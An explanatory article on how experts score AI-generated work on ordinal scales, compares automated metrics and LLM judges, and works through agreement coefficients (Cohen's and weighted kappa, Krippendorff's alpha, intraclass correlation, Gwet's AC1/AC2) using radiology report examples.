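# Expert scoring of AI-generated work on ordinal scales, and its use alongside automated metrics

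## What is scored, by whom, and on what kind of scale

A program can check a sum or a multiple-choice answer, but much of what people ask AI systems to write, such as a legal opinion or a medical report, has no answer key. It can be good in some ways and bad in others, so somebody has to judge it. Evaluators ask experts, meaning people qualified in the relevant field, to rate each piece on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5. Often they also calculate scores automatically for the same work, which is far cheaper, and then have to decide how far to trust each set of scores.

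Suppose an AI system has written 100 reports on X-ray images. Two radiologists read all of them and score each one 1 (unusable), 2 (needs major work), 3 (needs minor work) or 4 (usable as it stands). A language model, serving as an automated judge, reads the same reports and scores them on the same scale. Each report is an artefact, a finished piece of AI output that a rater scores as a unit; a translation or a code change would be one too. All three raters apply a rubric, a set of written criteria with a description of what earns each level. These descriptions matter most at the borders between levels. If the rubric leaves open whether a missing measurement counts as minor or major work, each rater will decide privately, and perhaps differently.

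Radiologists used almost exactly this scale to evaluate *CXR-LLaVA*, a model that interprets chest X-rays. They found 51.3% of its 150 reports acceptable without revision, 21.3% acceptable after minor revision, 5.3% acceptable after major revision, and 22.0% unacceptable. For the reference reports on the same images, the corresponding shares were 54.0%, 30.0%, 4.0% and 12.0%. The two sets had similar shares of reports acceptable without revision, but the model had almost twice as many unacceptable ones.

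A scale like this is ordinal, meaning that a 3 is better than a 2 and a 4 is better than a 3, but the two steps may not be the same size. The term comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales into four levels. Nominal scales only label things, like the numbers on football shirts. Ordinal scales rank them. Interval scales also have equal steps, as Celsius temperature does, and ratio scales add a true zero, as length does. For Stevens, a statistic suits a scale if it remains valid after any renumbering the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the order, so by this criterion the median is suitable but the mean is not.

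The numbers assigned to the levels can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose two systems each write 100 reports, and system A gets a 3 on every one while system B gets 60 fours and 40 ones. A has the higher mean, 3.0 against 2.8. If the top level is numbered 6 instead of 4, because a report that needs no edits saves far more time than one that needs small repairs, the order of the levels stays the same but B leads by 4.0 to 3.0. The median puts B ahead under both numberings, but it doesn't show the 40 unusable reports, so the count at each level is worth reporting alongside any summary statistic.

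Stevens granted that taking means of ordinal scores, though "illegal" under his rules, often leads to fruitful results, but he warned that the means are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, notes that psychologists still routinely learn these rules. Statisticians have been less impressed. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people who used the typology to design statistical software were ignoring both the classical criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. For scores of AI work, Stevens's rules are best used as a warning that a conclusion depends on the numbering if it flips when the levels are given different numbers.

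### Scoring formats

The simplest format is one overall score per artefact, as in the 100-report case. The rater must then decide how to weigh strengths against flaws, such as a correct finding against a clumsy sentence.

The alternative is to score each dimension of quality separately, which can show differences that a single score would probably hide. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 20 physicians gave 200 evaluations of AI-simplified reports. They rated the report at least "readable" in 84.5% of evaluations, at least "understandable" in 82.0%, and at least "correct" in only 72.0%. They preferred the radiologist's version 74.0% of the time but judged the AI version better suited to patients 81.0% of the time.

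A checklist breaks the judgement into criteria that a piece of work either meets or misses. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 elements that the answer must contain. In the paper's checklist method, an automated judge gives each element a 0 or a 1, and the sum is the score. This works where experts can write down beforehand what a good answer contains. However, a plain sum weights every element equally, so an X-ray report would lose one point whether it omitted the date or the tumour.

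Grading errors by severity addresses that problem. The rater can mark each error in the text and give it a weight, or grade the whole artefact by its worst failing. RADPEER, an ordinal scale used in radiology, is of the second type. A reviewer grades a disagreement with a colleague's reading and notes whether it is likely to matter clinically. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, three thoracic radiologists applied RADPEER without knowing who or what had written each report. They gave the worst grade, 3b, to 13.9% of the reports written by radiologists and to between 5.3% and 43.0% of those generated by AI, depending on which of the five models was used.

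A rater can also compare two artefacts side by side and pick the better one. Many evaluators find this easier than absolute scoring, and *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) calls it more robust. However, the better of the two can still be useless. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that generate video with sound, therefore uses both methods. Its annotators compare pairs to decide which voice sounds more natural, but they rate on-screen text on a three-level scale (Good, OK, Poor) because two systems that both produce gibberish would tie in a comparison.

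No single evaluation format dominates. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, hand-coded 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people evaluated longer AI-generated texts. Yes-or-no judgements made up 26% of the formats, pairwise comparison 22%, Likert scales (ordered response options) 22%, numeric scales 21%, unordered categories 13% and rankings 3%, with some papers using more than one. Among papers that gave any background on the raters, 50% had recruited people they described as domain experts, 31% had recruited students, and 13% had used the papers' own authors. The most common number of raters was three. Only about half of the papers with more than one rater reported how well the raters agreed.

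### Four families of automated metric

An automated metric is any score that a computer produces without a person reading the artefact. Families of these metrics differ mainly in their inputs.

Text-overlap metrics compare the artefact with a reference that a human wrote. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best-known one, on the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates the share of those in the machine translation that also occur in the reference. It counts a repeated word only as many times as the word appears in the reference, so "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 on single words, not 7/7, against "The cat is on the mat". The final score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the translation is shorter than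 the reference. *ROUGE* (2004) scores summaries in a similar way, by counting the words and word sequences they share with human-written ones.

These metrics compare only word forms. If the reference is "There is no fracture of the left wrist", the incorrect candidate "There is a fracture of the left wrist" matches 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 word pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 0.59. The correct candidate "The left wrist shows no fracture" scores 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

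That example is unfair to BLEU in one respect, since its inventors, Papineni and colleagues, never meant it for single sentences. They warned that sentence scores will often differ from human judgement and that the metric need only match it on average over a whole test set. This is the difference between item level, where evaluators compare scores artefact by artefact, and system level, where they compare the average scores of whole AI systems. Even at system level, the premise gets weaker as the work gets more open-ended, because a consulting report could take thousands of good forms while a sentence has only a handful of good translations. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, called similarity to references a red herring and doubted that overlap scores could be trusted outside a few uses such as ranking translation systems.

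Embedding metrics compare meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, with similar meanings getting similar lists. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares the embedding of every word piece in the candidate with that of every word piece in the reference, so a synonym earns credit. Across 363 translation and image-captioning systems, it correlated better with human judgements than existing metrics did. It still needs a reference, and it can miss small words that reverse the meaning. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a test with 20 pairs of sentences in which embedding metrics gave high similarity to a sentence and its negation. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for edits that BERTScore would not penalise,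 and found that numbers, dates and pronouns could be changed without a penalty, though only in some of the texts. Such errors matter in X-ray reports, where most of the content is in details like "no", "left" and "3 cm".

Executable tests score work that can be run, such as code. A programmer writes checks, a computer runs the AI's code against them, and the score is the share of checks that pass. This method needs no reference text, and the code's wording does not affect the score. But the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check, and they do not measure whether a colleague could read or maintain the code. In an X-ray report, such tests can check only minor details, such as whether the required sections are present.

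Automated judges receive the most input, including the artefact, the rubric, the original request and, if there is one, a reference. They can use any of the formats above and can explain their scores. They have no access to material the evaluator leaves out of the prompt, so a judge that receives the report without the X-ray can assess whether the report is coherent, but not whether the fracture exists. Inputs can also be too long for a judge. Dev and colleagues could not use Prometheus, a model trained for grading, on records of AI agents at work, because it accepts about 4,000 tokens and the records ran to tens of thousands. Dev and colleagues also list known biases, including favouring longer answers, favouring the judge's own output, and being swayed by the order in which answers appear.

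### Why evaluators use both

Expert time is the main reason for using automated metrics alongside expert scoring. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, one expert comparison took over an hour, and the average first review took 109 minutes and cost about $86. At that rate, having two specialists each read the same 100 reports would take about 363 hours in total and cost about $17,200, and they would have to repeat the work for the next version of the model. Dev and colleagues found that an automated judge needed less than a thousandth of the time and money that even non-expert graders did.

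*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tracked the evaluation methods used in 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% of papers used conventional automatic metrics throughout that period. The share using automated judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

Automated scores may measure something other than what the evaluator cares about, and papers often don't say what the scores are supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that the papers named the quality a metric stood for in only 21% to 36% of mentions. Evaluators therefore keep some expert scores to check the automated ones. This only helps if the expert scores are themselves sound, and "sound" can mean two things.

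### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which scoring the same artefacts again, with the same raters or others, gives the same scores. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Validity requires reliability, because a score that changes at random from one reading to the next cannot be a good measure of anything. But even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. For example, if two radiologists both unthinkingly reward long reports, their scores may agree closely but measure length.

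How well an automated judge appears to perform can depend on whose ratings it is compared with. In SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, three experts and five crowd workers each rated every summary. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one automated judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. Random clicking by the crowd workers does not explain the gap, because each panel's combined scores were reliable. The two panels were consistently measuring different things, and reliability figures cannot establish which of them, if either, was measuring summary quality.

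A reliability figure also depends on the artefacts being scored. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines the coefficient KR-20, which rises when the items on a checklist tend to be met or missed together. One judge received a low value of 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would have received the same value on those responses, so the low figure came largely from the set of responses.

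### Agreement and association

Agreement is how often, or how closely, two raters give the same level. Association is how far they put the artefacts in the same order, whatever levels they use, and correlations measure this. The two can come apart completely. Suppose one of the radiologists gives 20 of the reports a 1, 45 a 2, 35 a 3 and none a 4, and the automated judge always scores one level higher:

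| | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 | Judge: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: 1** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expert: 2** | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| **Expert: 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| **Expert: 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge and the radiologist put the reports in the same order but never give the same score. Whether this is a good judge depends on the job. If the hospital wants to find the 35 best reports, the judge is as useful as the radiologist. But if the hospital sends out every report the judge scores 4 without anyone reading it, 35 reports that need work will reach patients. A constant gap is easy to correct by subtracting one level from the judge's scores, once somebody has collected enough expert scores to notice it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare (2026)*, a review of medical uses, therefore advises reading correlation and agreement separately.

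Choosing an automated judge only by how often it matches the experts' scores can favor one that doesn't distinguish between summaries. On fluency, the median expert score was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the SummEval summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would match the experts 86% of the time. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested two models as judges. Gemma 3 matched the experts on 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, mostly because they gave lower scores. Yet their scores before rounding had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts', 0.25 and 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

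## Measuring agreement when the categories are ordered

Take the two radiologists who scored the same 100 X-ray reports from 1 (unusable) to 4 (usable as it stands), and call them A and B. Suppose their scores fall like this:

| | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 1** | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **A: 2** | 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| **A: 3** | 1 | 5 | 26 | 8 | 40 |
| **A: 4** | 0 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 30 |
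| **Total** | 9 | 20 | 40 | 31 | 100 |

The two radiologists gave the same score to 64 reports, shown on the diagonal. Their scores differed by one level on another 31, so they were within one level of each other on 95 reports. They differed by two levels on the remaining 5 and never by three.

Whether 64% agreement is good depends partly on how often two raters would match if they ignored the reports. Most coefficients in this field subtract an estimate of that rate, and they differ in how they estimate it and how they treat near misses.

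### Cohen's kappa

A gives a 4 to 30% of the reports and B gives a 4 to 31%. If their scores had nothing to do with each other, both would still give a 4 to the same report 0.30 × 0.31 = 9.3% of the time. The same multiplication gives 0.9% for level 1, 4% for level 2 and 16% for level 3, which adds up to 30.2%. Cohen's kappa, which Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, trace to a paper by Jacob Cohen from 1960, is the share of the remaining room that the raters fill:

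kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

= (0.64 − 0.302) / (1 − 0.302) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means that every score matches, 0 means no more matches than expected, and a negative value means fewer.

Kappa's baseline is the agreement that two raters would reach if they scored independently but each still used the categories as often as they do now, so it changes when their use of the categories changes. *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) illustrates this with two tables, each with 100 items and two categories. The raters agree on 60 items in both tables. In one table they use the first category 60 and 70 times, which gives an expected agreement of 54% and a kappa of 0.13. In the other they use it 60 and 30 times, which gives an expected agreement of 46% and a kappa of 0.26. Kappa is higher for the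 pair whose use of the categories differs more because their expected agreement is lower.

Kappa also ignores the order of the levels. It treats scores of 3 and 4 for the same report as complete disagreement, just like scores of 1 and 4. That makes sense for the unordered categories Cohen designed it for, but on a quality scale it discards most of the table's information about the 36 mismatches.

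### Credit for near misses

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit. A match earns 1, scores at opposite ends of the scale earn 0, and everything else earns something in between. Evaluators mostly use one of two schemes. On a four-level scale, linear weights give 0.67 for scores one level apart and 0.33 for two levels apart. Quadratic weights give 0.89 and 0.56. The general rule is

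credit = 1 − (levels apart / most levels possible apart)^a

with a = 1 for linear and a = 2 for quadratic weights.

Under linear weights the radiologists receive 64 + 31 × 0.67 + 5 × 0.33, or about 86.3 credits out of 100. The expected credit is calculated from the product of the row and column totals for every cell of the table, not only the diagonal. Two raters with the same totals who scored independently would match on 30.2% of reports, be one level apart on 44.2%, two apart on 19.8% and three apart on 5.8%, for an expected credit of 66.3. Kappa is therefore (0.863 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.59. Under quadratic weights the observed credit is 94.3, the expected credit is 80.5, and kappa is 0.71.

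The three kappas from this one table range from 0.48 to 0.71 only because they penalize near misses differently. Quadratic weights treat a 3 against a 4 as almost full agreement. That may be fair if the scores will be averaged, but it's much less fair if the hospital sends out every report scored 4 and has somebody edit every report scored 3.

Quadratic kappa can also be the same for raters who rarely match exactly and raters who often do. Klein reproduces two tables, each with 30 items on a three-level scale, to show this problem, which the statistician Matthijs Warrens identified. The raters match exactly on 10% of the items in the first table and 67% in the second, but quadratic kappa is 0.00 in both. Quadratic kappa depends on whether one rater's high scores tend to go with the other's, and they don't in either table. Nearly all the matches in the second table are in the middle level,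 and quadratic kappa can stay at zero however many of those there are.

Conversely, the automated judge that always scored one level above the radiologist has an unweighted kappa of −0.33, a linear kappa of 0.12 and a quadratic kappa of 0.51. A reader who saw only the quadratic kappa would probably not guess that the two raters never gave the same score.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa handles two raters who both score everything. Real panels often have more raters and gaps in the data. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, copes with both. It works with disagreement instead of agreement:

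alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed part is the average disagreement between scores of the same artefact. For the expected part, alpha throws all the scores into one pool, whoever gave them, and takes the average disagreement over every possible pair. It therefore treats the raters as interchangeable, while Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's own habits. (Fleiss' kappa, a common choice for three or more raters, pools the scores as well. Klein points out that, despite its name, it is not a generalisation of Cohen's.)

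Alpha lets the user choose how to measure disagreement, and its ordinal version does not assume equal steps between levels. The distance between two levels is the number of scores in the pool between them, plus half the scores at each of the two levels. The radiologists' pool has 200 scores: 19 ones, 40 twos, 80 threes and 61 fours. The distance is 9.5 + 20 = 29.5 from 1 to 2, 60 from 2 to 3, and 70.5 from 3 to 4. Longer distances are sums of these steps, so the distance from 1 to 3 is 89.5. Squaring the distances and averaging them gives an observed disagreement of 1,842 and an expected disagreement of 6,022, so alpha is 1 − 1,842/6,022 = 0.69.

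This solves Stevens's problem to the extent that renumbering the levels cannot change the result if their order stays the same. But the distances now depend on how often raters used each level, not on how much a mistake matters. After squaring, confusing a 3 with a 4 counts 5.7 times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2, because threes and fours are common here. If the hospital cares most about telling unusable reports from repairable ones, confusing a 1 with a 2 should count more. Alpha is 0.71 with equal steps and 0.49 when only exact matches count, so in this table giving credit for near misses raises alpha a lot, while using ordinal distances instead of equal steps changes it little.

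### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation depends on why scores differ. Some artefacts are better than others, some raters are more severe, and the remaining variation is residual error, such as when a rater is tired or reads one criterion differently. Analysis of variance estimates how much each source contributes to the variation. For the radiologists, differences between reports contribute a variance of 0.63 and residual error contributes 0.26. Severity contributes almost nothing, because the two radiologists' average scores are 2.90 and 2.93.

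There are two main versions:

consistency = artefact variance / (artefact variance + residual variance)

absolute agreement = artefact variance / (artefact variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Consistency and absolute agreement are both 0.71 here because the raters are equally severe on average. For the automated judge that always scored one level too high, consistency is 1.00 but absolute agreement is only 0.52. Consistency is enough for ranking artefacts if the same raters scored all of them, but applying a fixed pass mark requires absolute agreement.

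The second choice is whether to report the reliability of one rater's scores or of an average across raters. Averaging the scores of k raters divides the rater and residual variances by k, because individual differences partly cancel out. One radiologist's score has a reliability of 0.71, and the average of both has a reliability of 0.83. A third, equally reliable radiologist would raise it to 0.88. The raters are equally skilled in all three cases, so an intraclass correlation can badly mislead readers who don't know how many raters' scores were averaged.

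The single-rater figure equals quadratic kappa because the two are nearly the same calculation. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe kappa as directly analogous to the intraclass correlation. Both measures treat the steps between levels as equal. They also fall when the artefacts are similar in quality, even if the raters are as careful as ever, because there is little variance between artefacts to detect.

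### Near-total agreement with a kappa of zero

AI output is often good enough that experts give most of it the top scores, and kappa causes the most confusion in such cases. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tag thousands of health questions from consumer benchmarks with attributes such as topic and level of risk. To check the tags, two physicians independently rated how reasonable each one was, from 1 to 5, on a sample of 80 questions. Depending on the attribute, both physicians gave the tag at least a 4 on 92% to 95% of the questions and identical scores on 83% to 87%, but Cohen's kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18.

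The arithmetic is easiest to follow if a 4 or 5 counts as accepting the tag and anything lower as rejecting it. For level of risk, the published rates imply that one physician accepted all 64 tags that both had rated, while the other accepted 60. They therefore agreed on 60 of 64, or 93.75%. The agreement expected by chance is also 93.75% (100% × 93.75%), so kappa is exactly zero. It would be zero whichever four tags the second physician had rejected, because a physician who accepts every tag gives no evidence of being able to tell good tags from bad ones.

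Rajkomar and colleagues attribute the low kappa to skewed scores and conclude that the physicians reached a genuine consensus. This is reasonable for their main purpose, which was to learn whether physicians find the tags acceptable, because both physicians accepted almost all of them. But the data contain hardly any evidence that the two would agree on which tags are bad. On level of risk, none of the four rejections was shared. The study took half its sample from questions on which two language models disagreed, but this still produced too few bad tags to test whether the physicians would agree on them.

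The paper also says the physicians' disagreements were always borderline, such as a 3 against a 4. But in its table, the physicians were within one point of each other on 94% to 97% of the questions, so they were at least two points apart on the other 3% to 6%.

### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different baseline to deal with this. He assumes that raters are certain about some artefacts and guess on others, and that only the guesses can produce agreement by chance. With two categories, a guess is a coin toss, so when at least one rater is guessing they match half the time. The remaining problem is to estimate how often raters guess, which nobody can observe. Gwet takes an even spread of scores as a hint of guessing and a lopsided spread as a hint of certainty. For any number of categories, this leads to

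expected agreement = sum of p × (1 − p) over all categories / (number of categories − 1)

where p is the share of all scores in a category, averaged over the raters. Putting this into the kappa formula gives AC1. AC2 does the same with partial credit, multiplying the expected agreement by the average credit in the table of weights and by the number of categories. For the 100 X-ray reports, AC1 is 0.53, and AC2 is 0.70 with linear and 0.83 with quadratic weights. For the physicians' decisions on level of risk, AC1 is 0.93 where kappa was zero.

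The case for AC1 is that it stays close to the agreement people see in the table. With two categories, its expected agreement cannot exceed 50%, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, so skewed scores cannot raise it to the level of the observed agreement. In a fictional example from Klein, two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 items, yet kappa is −0.02, while AC1 is 0.94. Klein thinks AC1 arguably represents the data more accurately.

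Vach and Gerke (2023) object in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that with two categories, Gwet's formula for chance agreement becomes 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of scores in one category. This is the probability that two independent raters with the same habits *disagree*. As a result, if the percentage of matches stays the same while the scores become more concentrated in one category, kappa falls because chance matches are more likely, but AC1 rises.

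AC1 can be high even when the raters' judgements are unrelated. If two raters each accept 90% of artefacts, independently of each other, they will match on 82%, and AC1 will be 0.78. Vach and Gerke also consider two raters who disagree as often as their 90% acceptance rates allow, so that they never reject the same artefact. These raters still match on 80%, and AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

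Klein's example is a case of this kind. One rater put 2 items in the rare category and the other put 5 there, with no item in common. Their agreement was the lowest possible given those totals, yet AC1 is 0.94.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* by Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) recommends AC2 for evaluating AI, on the grounds that alpha can understate agreement when scores are skewed. The study compared human scores with those of six language models, which rated answers and documents from legal research systems on a four-level scale. GPT-4o, which ranked first on every coefficient, matched the human scores 56% of the time. Its kappa was 0.35, its alpha 0.70, and its AC2 0.63 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights. Alpha fell between the two AC2 values for five of the six judges, including GPT-4o. In these data, the choice of weights mattered at least as much as the choice between alpha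 and AC2.

AC1 is acceptable as an adjusted percentage of matches if the only question is how often two raters will give the same answer. It doesn't show that they can tell good work from bad, and switching to it because kappa is low removes a warning without adding evidence that they can. When scores are very skewed, two numbers are more informative than either coefficient: how often the raters matched overall, and how many of the artefacts rejected by either rater were rejected by both. For the physicians' ratings of level of risk, these are 60 of 64 and 0 of 4.

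### Choosing a coefficient

All of these figures describe the same 100 reports:

| Measure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 64% | How often the two give the same score |
| Agreement within one level | 95% | How often they avoid a large disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | Exact matches beyond those expected from their habits |
| Linear kappa | 0.59 | The same, if each extra level apart is equally bad |
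| Quadratic kappa | 0.71 | The same, if large gaps are far worse than small ones |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.69 | Closeness of interchangeable raters, with distances based on use of the levels |
| AC1 | 0.53 | Exact matches, if lopsided scores indicate certainty |
| AC2, linear / quadratic | 0.70 / 0.83 | The same, with credit for near misses |
| Intraclass correlation, one rater | 0.71 | How far a single score reflects differences between reports |
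| Intraclass correlation, average of two | 0.83 | How far the average score does so |

All of these numbers are correct, so an author can quote 0.48 to make the scoring look weak, or 0.83 or 95% to make it look strong. Evaluators can avoid choosing a coefficient for the result it gives by picking it before they collect any scores, based on how they'll use the scores.

If researchers will average the scores to compare AI systems, large gaps between raters distort the results most, so quadratic kappa or the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is suitable. If each level triggers a different action, unweighted kappa is suitable because it credits only exact matches. Krippendorff's alpha is the practical option for a panel with changing members and missing scores.

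When only one boundary between categories matters, the simplest approach is to split the scale there. Suppose the hospital plans to send out every report that scores a 4. Radiologist B would release 31 reports. Radiologist A agrees on 22 of them, wants minor work on 8 and major work on 1. These counts answer the hospital's question better than any coefficient. Kappa for this two-way decision is 0.60, compared with 0.48 for the full scale, although both are calculated from the same scores.

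### "Substantial" agreement and other labels

Papers commonly describe their coefficient using Landis and Koch's labels: slight (up to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). On this scale, the radiologists' agreement is moderate when measured with kappa, substantial with quadratic kappa and almost perfect with quadratic AC2.

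Landis and Koch made up their labels for ranges of kappa to discuss one example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patient records into four levels, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They gave the same diagnosis for 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of 69 New Orleans patients, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that a kappa of, say, 0.61 is enough for any particular purpose.

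The same paper shows that the label depends on how a match is defined. Landis and Koch recalculated kappa under looser definitions of a match to find out where the neurologists disagreed. When they counted neighbouring levels as full agreement, kappa rose to 0.60 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.79 for the New Orleans patients. The New Orleans label went from "fair" to "substantial", although every diagnosis stayed the same. The same change raises kappa for the radiologists' table from 0.48 to 0.80.

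The number of levels also affects kappa. If two raters each choose the correct level 85% of the time, with all levels equally common and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, their kappa will be 0.49 on a two-level scale, 0.64 on a four-level scale, and 0.69 on a ten-level scale. The raters are equally accurate on each scale, but the label for their agreement goes from moderate to substantial because a chance match is less likely with more levels.

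The labels fit AC1 and AC2 worst. According to Vach and Gerke, researchers have applied them to AC1 at least since Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) compared it with kappa on diagnoses of personality disorder. AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot, so using the same labels for it makes agreement on the same scores sound better. A review of methods for radiology, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also calls this practice inappropriate.

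Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. They come from content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. By convention, researchers in that field rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. The radiologists' scores would support tentative conclusions with ordinal distances (0.69) but would be discarded if only exact matches count (0.49), so this result depends on the chosen distance too. The cut-offs also apply to one reader's coding. Evaluators who average several experts' scores for each artefact can get a reliable average even when the alpha for individual scores is well below 0.67.

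A better threshold is based on the consequences of being wrong. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives two competing sets of labels, but first notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Scores that are too noisy to decide whether one report goes to a patient may be adequate for comparing two AI systems over a thousand reports.

### What to publish

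The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is the table of scores. From the 16 numbers at the start of this section, a reader can calculate every coefficient above, change the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable, and see whether one rater is more severe. With three or more raters, a file listing each rater's score for each artefact allows the same analyses, and also lets analysts fit models that separate severity from other error.

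A reported coefficient needs its full name, including the weights or distance, so "kappa = 0.71" or "alpha = 0.69" is not enough. It also needs the number of levels on the scale, even if the raters left some unused. Klein warns that software that infers the levels from the data can return wrong results. If no report had received a 1, a program might assume three levels instead of four, and scores one level apart would then receive a quadratic credit of 0.75 instead of 0.89.

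A confidence interval shows how much the coefficient could vary with the choice of artefacts. With 100 reports, the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.62 for the radiologists' kappa and from about 0.59 to 0.83 for quadratic kappa. Many evaluations of expert work use far fewer artefacts, so their intervals will be wider. Several software packages also supply a variance formula for Fleiss' kappa that is invalid for confidence intervals, as Gwet shows in *Large-sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*.

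These intervals also treat the raters as fixed, so they indicate what would happen if the same two radiologists scored more reports, not if two other radiologists did the scoring. In Klein's small example with five raters and ten items, alpha is 0.39. The interval is 0.11 to 0.67 for the same five raters and −0.08 to 0.86 once it allows for other raters. Gwet's method for this second interval leaves out one rater at a time and needs at least three, so a study with two experts cannot use it to estimate how much its result depends on the choice of experts.

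Readers need to know how many raters scored each artefact, whether the same people rated throughout, and whether the coefficient applies to one rater's scores or to the average across raters. If two radiologists score every report in the study but only one will check reports in the hospital, the relevant reliability is the single-rater value of 0.71, not the 0.83 for the average of two.

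## Modelling raters and analysing ordinal scores

An agreement coefficient shows how much raters differ but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital can correct for a strict radiologist by adding a constant to her scores, but this won't help if she scored inconsistently because she was tired.

Suppose the average score over all reports and radiologists is 2.9 on the four-level scale, and a radiologist gives one report a 2. Her score has five parts:

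2.0 = 2.9 (overall average) + 0.6 (quality of the report) − 0.3 (her severity) − 0.5 (her reaction to this report) − 0.7 (occasion error)

A radiologist's score for an AI-generated report can have several sources. In this example, the report is better than most, and she is a little stricter than her colleagues. She also dislikes something about this particular report, perhaps the way it hedges every finding, that would bother other radiologists less. The rest is occasion error, the part of the score that would change if she scored the same report on another day.

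Analysts cannot observe these parts directly, so they estimate them from many scores. They can estimate severity once two raters have scored the same reports. To separate a rater's reaction to a report from occasion error, they need the rater to score that report at least twice, preferably after forgetting the first score. The two radiologists scored each of their 100 reports only once, so their residual variance of 0.26 includes both reaction and occasion error.

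Automated judges can easily score the same work repeatedly. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), every judge scored every essay in a collection several times, for a total of over 100,000 scorings, far more than a human panel could realistically deliver. Students wrote the essays, but the same design would work for AI output.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. If every rater r scores every artefact a once, the model is

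X(a,r) = μ + α(a) + ρ(r) + ε(a,r)

where μ is the overall average, α is how far the artefact lies above or below it, ρ is the rater's severity (negative for a strict rater), and ε is the rater's reaction plus occasion error. If these parts are unrelated to each other, their variances add up to the variance of the scores.

A generalizability study estimates the variances from one batch of scores. A decision study then uses them to predict how reliable the scores would be under a different design, such as averaging three raters' scores.

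When raters are the only source of error, this is the same calculation as for the intraclass correlation. Suppose the variances are 0.90 for the artefacts, 0.15 for rater severity and 0.40 for the residual. Consistency rises from 0.69 with one rater to 0.87 with three, and absolute agreement rises from 0.62 to 0.83.

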